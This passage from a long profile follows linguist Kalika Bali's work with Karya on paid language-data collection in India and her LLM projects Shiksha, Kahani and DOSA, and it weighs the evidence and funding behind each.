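| YouTube comments chosen by a model trained on Chinese | 36% |
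| YouTube comments chosen by a model trained on English | 21% |
| Searching for adjectives associated with women | 0–3% |

GPT-3.5 had 92% of its sentences judged usable. This figure is far higher than the others but isn't comparable with them, because the researchers had asked GPT-3.5 for biased sentences and then removed only those that made no sense in India. Its sentences were also simple and repetitive.

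The team then consulted women directly at a workshop in Lucknow, run with the Milaan Foundation, a women's empowerment charity. The 14 participants were aged 18 to 24 and mostly university students. They made up stories about two frogs, and tended to call the female frog afraid and weak and the male one brave and curious. They never settled on a definition of gender bias, but they produced more than 80 sentences that illustrated it.

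The second study, in Kannauj, went badly. Fifteen women from low-income households used Karya's app to read Hindi translations of GPT-3.5 sentences and pick the most and least biased in each set of four. Agreement between the women was about 0.08, close to chance, and rose only to 0.11 when the researchers dropped answers given in under 30 seconds. In 30% of cases, a woman picked the same sentence as both most and least biased.

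Interviews afterwards showed why. Most of the women hadn't understood the training, which the team gave by video call, and they found the formal Hindi difficult. About 30% of the sentences didn't suit rural India, including some about cowboys, Thanksgiving and mowing the lawn. The team had given village women a task that worked with city annotators, without involving them in redesigning it. Bali's design step is meant to prevent this mistake. The researchers blamed the task, not the women, and called for simpler tasks, better training and sentences that fit the setting.

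Karya has since greatly expanded this work through Project Sanmati, which, like the Hindi study, has Gates Foundation funding. By 2025 the project had worked with 20,000 low-income women in eight states and collected more than 15,000 sentences in six languages, and it was planning a benchmark for gender bias. Karya doesn't report how closely these women agreed with each other, which is important to know after the work in Kannauj.

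### Fewer than one error in a hundred?

Bali told TIME that data from Karya typically has an error rate below 1%, and that good wages improve its quality. She knows the data well because she uses it, but she is also an unpaid member of Karya's oversight board, and her employer is one of Karya's clients. TIME did not report what she counted as an error or who measured the rate.

The Marathi study offers a rough comparison. From each group, the researchers listened to about 30 recordings that the fine-tuned system had failed to match, and found that some were good. Their breakdown implies that about one recording in six had a real problem, such as a misread word, a stutter or a voice too quiet to hear. The students did no better than the others. These were unchecked recordings from a pilot, whereas Karya now validates recordings and pays extra for accurate ones. An error rate below 1% is therefore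 plausible for data that has passed the checks, but probably not for what workers first record. Measuring how much higher wages contribute would require comparing similar workers on different pay.

### Donors, work and ownership

In 2023, grants paid the salaries of all 24 of Karya's full-time staff, and Perrigo warned that the model could collapse if donations stopped. He had also reported on Sama, which began as a non-profit fighting poverty, became a business and paid some Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label disturbing material for ChatGPT. Chopra responded that Karya's for-profit arm must donate any profit to its non-profit arm, so the founders gain nothing by cutting wages to win a contract. Karya had also turned down four offers of content moderation work that would have exposed workers to traumatic material. This answers the worry about greed well, but Karya still relied on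 donors to pay for training and pilots abroad in 2025.

Perrigo also asked whether Karya could grow if local non-profits had to bring in every worker. Chopra replied that more than 200 non-profits were ready to help, and that the main problem was too little work. The villagers' experience supports him, since each had finished all 1,287 tasks available, about six hours' work, for just under $50 with bonuses. Karya tells workers from the start that the job is a supplement, and it planned for them to move on after earning $1,500. Chopra admitted that none of its 30,000 workers had reached that sum, but said that transcription for a government project would soon bring the villagers more.

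Some workers have since reached that amount. Karya's 2025 report features one who had earned $1,500 and another who had earned $3,000, but both were data validators, and the other workers it features had earned between $333 and $464. Karya calls its work "helpful" for most workers and "consequential" for some. In 2023 Chopra wanted to reach 100 million people by 2030, while the current plan is to pay $100 million in wages in India by then, which would average one dollar per person if it reached that many people.

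Ownership is harder to settle. Bali complained at Stanford that companies make money from language data while the people who provide it stay invisible. Karya's royalty addresses this by giving workers a continuing stake in their recordings, but it covers only the dataset. A company can buy the recordings once and earn money for years from a product trained on them, and the arrangement TIME described gives the speakers no share of that money. Karya also helps create open datasets, such as Project Vaani's, to which nearly 48,000 people contributed speech in Indian dialects. Anyone can build on open data, including the speakers' own communities, but it earns no royalties because nobody has to pay for it.

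## What has she built with large language models, and what does she argue about them?

When OpenAI's GPT models appeared, Bali and several colleagues at Microsoft Research India met to decide what they could do with them. They had spent years building technology for particular languages and communities and wanted to apply that experience on a larger scale. This led to Project VeLLM, short for "UniVersal Empowerment with Large Language Models". The name is also the Tamil word for jaggery, an unrefined sugar.

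Bali told Microsoft Research in 2024 that VeLLM has three layers. The bottom layer is a general LLM such as GPT. The middle layer contains shared tools that adapt the LLM's output to a language or a subject, and the top layer contains applications for specific jobs. A better translation tool should therefore help every application that uses it.

### Lesson plans in Karnataka

The team first tried the idea in education, with an assistant called Shiksha that helps teachers write lesson plans. Many people were already making AI tools for pupils, but Bali's team chose teachers because one teacher can reach thousands of children over a career and teaches them how to learn as well as facts. The team interviewed more than a hundred teachers around India and found that lesson plans were "a big headache", since teachers had to write one for every class. In April 2024 Bali said Shiksha could produce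 a full plan, with activities and homework, in under seven minutes. The teacher could then ask for changes, such as an easier activity.

In *Shiksha Copilot*, Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues (2025) studied a later version with 1,043 teachers at 757 government schools in Karnataka from December 2024 to March 2025. Bali is not among the nine authors or in the acknowledgements, so credit for this trial belongs to her colleagues and their partners. Dennison and colleagues also trace the design to focus groups with 29 teachers, which may have been separate from the interviews Bali mentioned.

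The later version split school textbooks into short passages and indexed them. When GPT-4o drafted a plan, the system retrieved relevant passages so the plan would follow the state syllabus. A curator with expertise in the subject checked the English draft. A second model then translated it into Kannada, and another curator checked the translation. Teachers then made their own copies.

Curators changed only 4.1% of the 7,744 blocks of text in the English drafts, mostly to fix formatting. In Kannada they changed 94.4%, nearly always to fix the language. For example, the translator used a word for glasses where the lesson meant mirrors, and followed English sentences too literally. Only 26 Kannada plans went into this comparison, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The weak point was the middle layer of VeLLM's design, and people had to do much of the work it was meant to handle.

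Teachers had usually spent 45 to 90 minutes on a plan for their records, and most now finished in under 15. This isn't comparable with Bali's seven minutes, because most teachers in the trial started from plans that curators had already checked, and only 146 could generate a new plan with AI.

In surveys before and after the trial, 406 teachers reported saving an average of two hours a week on planning and feeling somewhat less stressed. The two-hour figure looks too high. About 61% of users made all their plans in a single day, averaging 2.6 plans each. If each plan saved 90 minutes, that would be less than four hours over the whole term. Yet even the less active teachers reported saving an hour and a half every week. Planning may have taken less time by March anyway, and Dennison and colleagues had no comparison group to rule that out.

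The researchers didn't measure whether pupils learned more. Teachers wanted pictures, especially in science and mathematics, and some said the "beginner" material was still too hard for their classes. One described a school with three teachers for seven classes, a shortage that faster lesson planning does little to fix.

### A blond princess in Kerala

Kahani, another of the group's projects, began when Bali's colleague Sameer Segal used generative AI to make stories for his daughter. A model asked to move *Frozen* to Kerala would draw the beaches and coconut trees but add a blond princess in a ballgown. Bali noticed that the text was usually fine, but the pictures didn't match it, as with a good Indian version of *Little Red Riding Hood* that a model could write. An image model also didn't recognize a *nazar battu*, a mask that people hang on a new house to keep off the evil eye.

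Bali and eight co-authors describe the storytelling tool in *Kahani* (Hamna, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2024). The tool uses GPT-4 Turbo to work out most of the cultural details before the image model, Stable Diffusion XL, draws anything. One test story was about a girl called Preeti in Dalhousie, a hill station in the Himalayas. GPT-4 Turbo first listed what the place and the name implied, then wrote the story, described each character and divided the plot into four scenes. Finally, it wrote instructions for each picture, replacing names and local words with descriptions. "Preeti" became a ten-year-old girl in a red woollen sweater, so the picture didn't depend on what the image model had learned about the name.

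In the podcast, Bali said the team was trying to anchor the pictures on reference images. The method in the paper uses written instructions instead. The team also tried fixing the characters' positions in advance, but got better pictures without doing so.

Eighteen parents and teachers compared Kahani's stories with ones from ChatGPT-4 and its image model, DALL-E 3, without knowing which was which. Kahani did as well or better in 27 of 36 comparisons. It did significantly better on cultural nuance, culture-specific words, accuracy of cultural elements and image consistency, but not on plot, choice of scenes or depiction of characters.

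The comparison slightly favored Kahani. The researchers told ChatGPT how long and how simple the stories should be, but gave it none of Kahani's step-by-step guidance on culture. A parent might have gotten stories closer to Kahani's by asking ChatGPT for local detail. People who liked a story tended to rate everything about it highly, often without being able to say why.

Kahani still made mistakes, including a 5,000-rupee note, which doesn't exist. A harder problem is that local detail can easily become a stereotype. One participant was fine with schoolboys playing cricket but wondered why they never played anything else.

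Others have continued the work. In *Who Gets Included in the AI Future*, Kahani co-author Sudharsan describes taking AI-made stories about personal finance to rural communities with Karya. People earned money by reading the stories aloud, which also produced speech data. She recalls that they found the characters relatable and talked about how they would save, but she gives no figures and doesn't say whether anyone saved more.

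Sudharsan and Hamna also worked, without Bali, on *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026). In workshops, people from Kerala, people from Tamil Nadu and blind or partially sighted people in Britain said how AI pictures should show objects that matter to them, such as Kerala's snake boats or a guide cane. The researchers turned the answers into scoring rules, so people who know the objects decided what a good picture of them looks like. An AI model then applied the rules, but the researchers found several limitations in the AI judge, much as the Samiksha researchers had with health answers.

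### Five clues and two guesses

Bali's team also wanted to test LLMs' knowledge of Indian cultures, but it is hard to ask people what matters in their own culture because, she said, to them a dish is just food and a greeting is just how they speak to their parents. So she and three colleagues turned the question into a game, which Seth, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) describe in *DOSA*.

They first used Karya to ask people in 18 states to name objects, foods, customs and other things that mattered in their state. New participants from each state then played a guessing game in pairs. One player offered up to five clues about an item without using a synonym, and the other had two guesses and couldn't ask questions. The game prompted players to suggest many more items afterwards, which brought the collection to 615.

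The researchers gave the players' clues to four models, along with the name of the state, and allowed each model two guesses. These are some of the results for the items from the original survey:

| State | Items | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerala | 16 | 75% | 69% | 62% | 19% |
| Haryana | 12 | 58% | 83% | 42% | 8% |
| Assam | 11 | 45% | 36% | 18% | 0% |
| Andhra Pradesh | 14 | 43% | 36% | 7% | 14% |
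| Chhattisgarh | 9 | 22% | 11% | 11% | 0% |

All four models did much worse on the items that players added after the game. Players had said that many of the survey items were well known across India, while the later ones were more local. The models also tended to choose the more famous of two similar things. For example, they confused Teej, a festival when women fast for their husbands, with Karwa Chauth, a similar festival that appears in Bollywood films.

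The state scores are rough, since GPT-4's 22% in Chhattisgarh means two right answers out of nine. Some failures came from the wording of the clues. Models did better when a clue began "this flower is", which suggests that they sometimes had the relevant information but failed to track what the clues referred to. Seth and colleagues tested models from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The game is still useful because it collects knowledge people would rarely think to write down, and models learn mostly from what people have written.

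### Waiting for someone else's model

In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, Chris Potts of Stanford asked Bali whether LLMs would empower people or centralise power. She was optimistic that they could solve the technical problem but worried about who would be able to build them.

Her example was a small community in Finland or the Russian Arctic that wanted machine translation. Before LLMs, it could collect its own data, take an open-source toolkit and build a system with a little help. She thought that was "just not possible" with large models. The community would have to wait for a university or a technology company to take an interest, which might not happen in a hundred years. Or it could keep using the older tools, but there might be nobody to maintain them, and they might not work with newer systems. She didn't think the people building LLMs wanted this outcome, but she thought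 they needed to be more aware of it.

After her TED talk, most of the mail Bali received came from people around the world who wanted help with their languages, and she had to tell them she didn't have time.

Part of her argument is weaker now, because developers can start from open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, instead of building a large model from nothing. The training examples in *UPDESH* (2025), which cover 13 Indian languages, more than doubled most of a small Meta Llama model's scores, even in languages outside the training set, though a few scores stayed very low. Sudharsan, who worked on it, counts more than 40,000 downloads. The translator in Shiksha was a version of Sarvam-1, Sarvam AI's small model for Indian languages, and part of its training data came from AI4Bharat's translation project.

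Adapting a model still takes computers, expertise and text, and the languages at the bottom of Joshi and colleagues' table lack the text. Computing power can be limited even at Microsoft, where the *DOSA* team had one graphics processor for its tests and used small versions of the open models, and most communities have much less of it.

Public programmes such as AI4Bharat, Adi Vaani and the government's Bhashini, which offers translation and speech tools, also help. But communities whose languages no organisation supports must still wait for a large one to choose them. They are probably better off waiting for a government than a company, since they can vote. Bali's worry therefore seems out of date for Kannada but still right for Idu Mishmi.

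She also wanted models that could run on "really tiny devices in the field". Even a good model for Hindi or Bangla was no use to her if it needed a powerful computer. She was particularly interested in quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely. Her team's Gondi translator, small enough for a cheap phone, showed that this could work. Shiksha instead ran GPT-4o in the cloud, and nearly 88% of teachers used it on smartphones. That suits a school with a connection, but it would be little help in a village like Amale, which had no signal.

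### "It is a tool"

By April 2024 Bali was talking more about what LLMs made possible, above all the years of data collection they could save. Her undated Microsoft Research profile also says that generative AI offers "unprecedented potential" for Indian languages. This change of emphasis doesn't show that she had dropped her earlier worry about concentration of power, since the podcast host didn't ask about it.

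When the host asked what might go wrong, in education and elsewhere, Bali replied that generative AI is a very powerful tool and that "humans must always have the agency over it". She compared it to the internet, which has done a lot of harm but also has regulations and a rough consensus about good uses. She said nobody thinks deepfakes are good. She wanted society to work out what rules and shared norms AI still lacked, but didn't propose any particular law.

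Shiksha shows how hard it is to tell whether people are keeping that agency. Teachers changed only about 1.5% of the plans they took from the system, but experienced teachers said in interviews that they adapted the plans in their heads and had no time to type the changes in. The low figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean blind acceptance. Many also needed a document mainly to satisfy officials. One teacher worried, half joking, that she might "stop thinking about the topics". Letting teachers edit the plans isn't enough if they have no time to do it.

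### Who pays?

Bali's claim that supporting small languages makes economic sense depends partly on the lower cost that fine-tuning has brought and partly on what people gain. As an example, she said that forest laws and government schemes reach Gondi speakers in Hindi, and that people would have a real idea of what they were allowed to do if the information were in Gondi. In a 2023 talk to Indian technology leaders, summarised in Microsoft Research's *Nasscom Future Forge 2023*, she also warned that neglecting sustainability when deploying AI could be expensive later.

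A service can be worth far more than it costs without anyone making a profit from it. Shiksha saved teachers time and worked in Kannada, an official language with a large market, yet philanthropic grants paid for its curators, deployment and LLM use. The partner organisation limited the AI features partly to control costs. The Gondi speakers who would gain most from reading forest laws are unlikely to be able to pay for software. Bali is probably right that this work is a sound investment, but for the smaller languages a government or donor will usually have to fund it.

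Microsoft has its own interest in this work because it is a major investor in OpenAI, whose models Shiksha and Kahani use, and Shiksha also relies on Microsoft's cloud services. The people who sent hate mail asking why a Microsoft researcher did this work therefore had a fair question. Bali's only answer at Stanford was that "you get used to some people trolling you". The *Kahani* team gave a more practical answer by publishing its code and designing the tool so that other developers could replace GPT-4.
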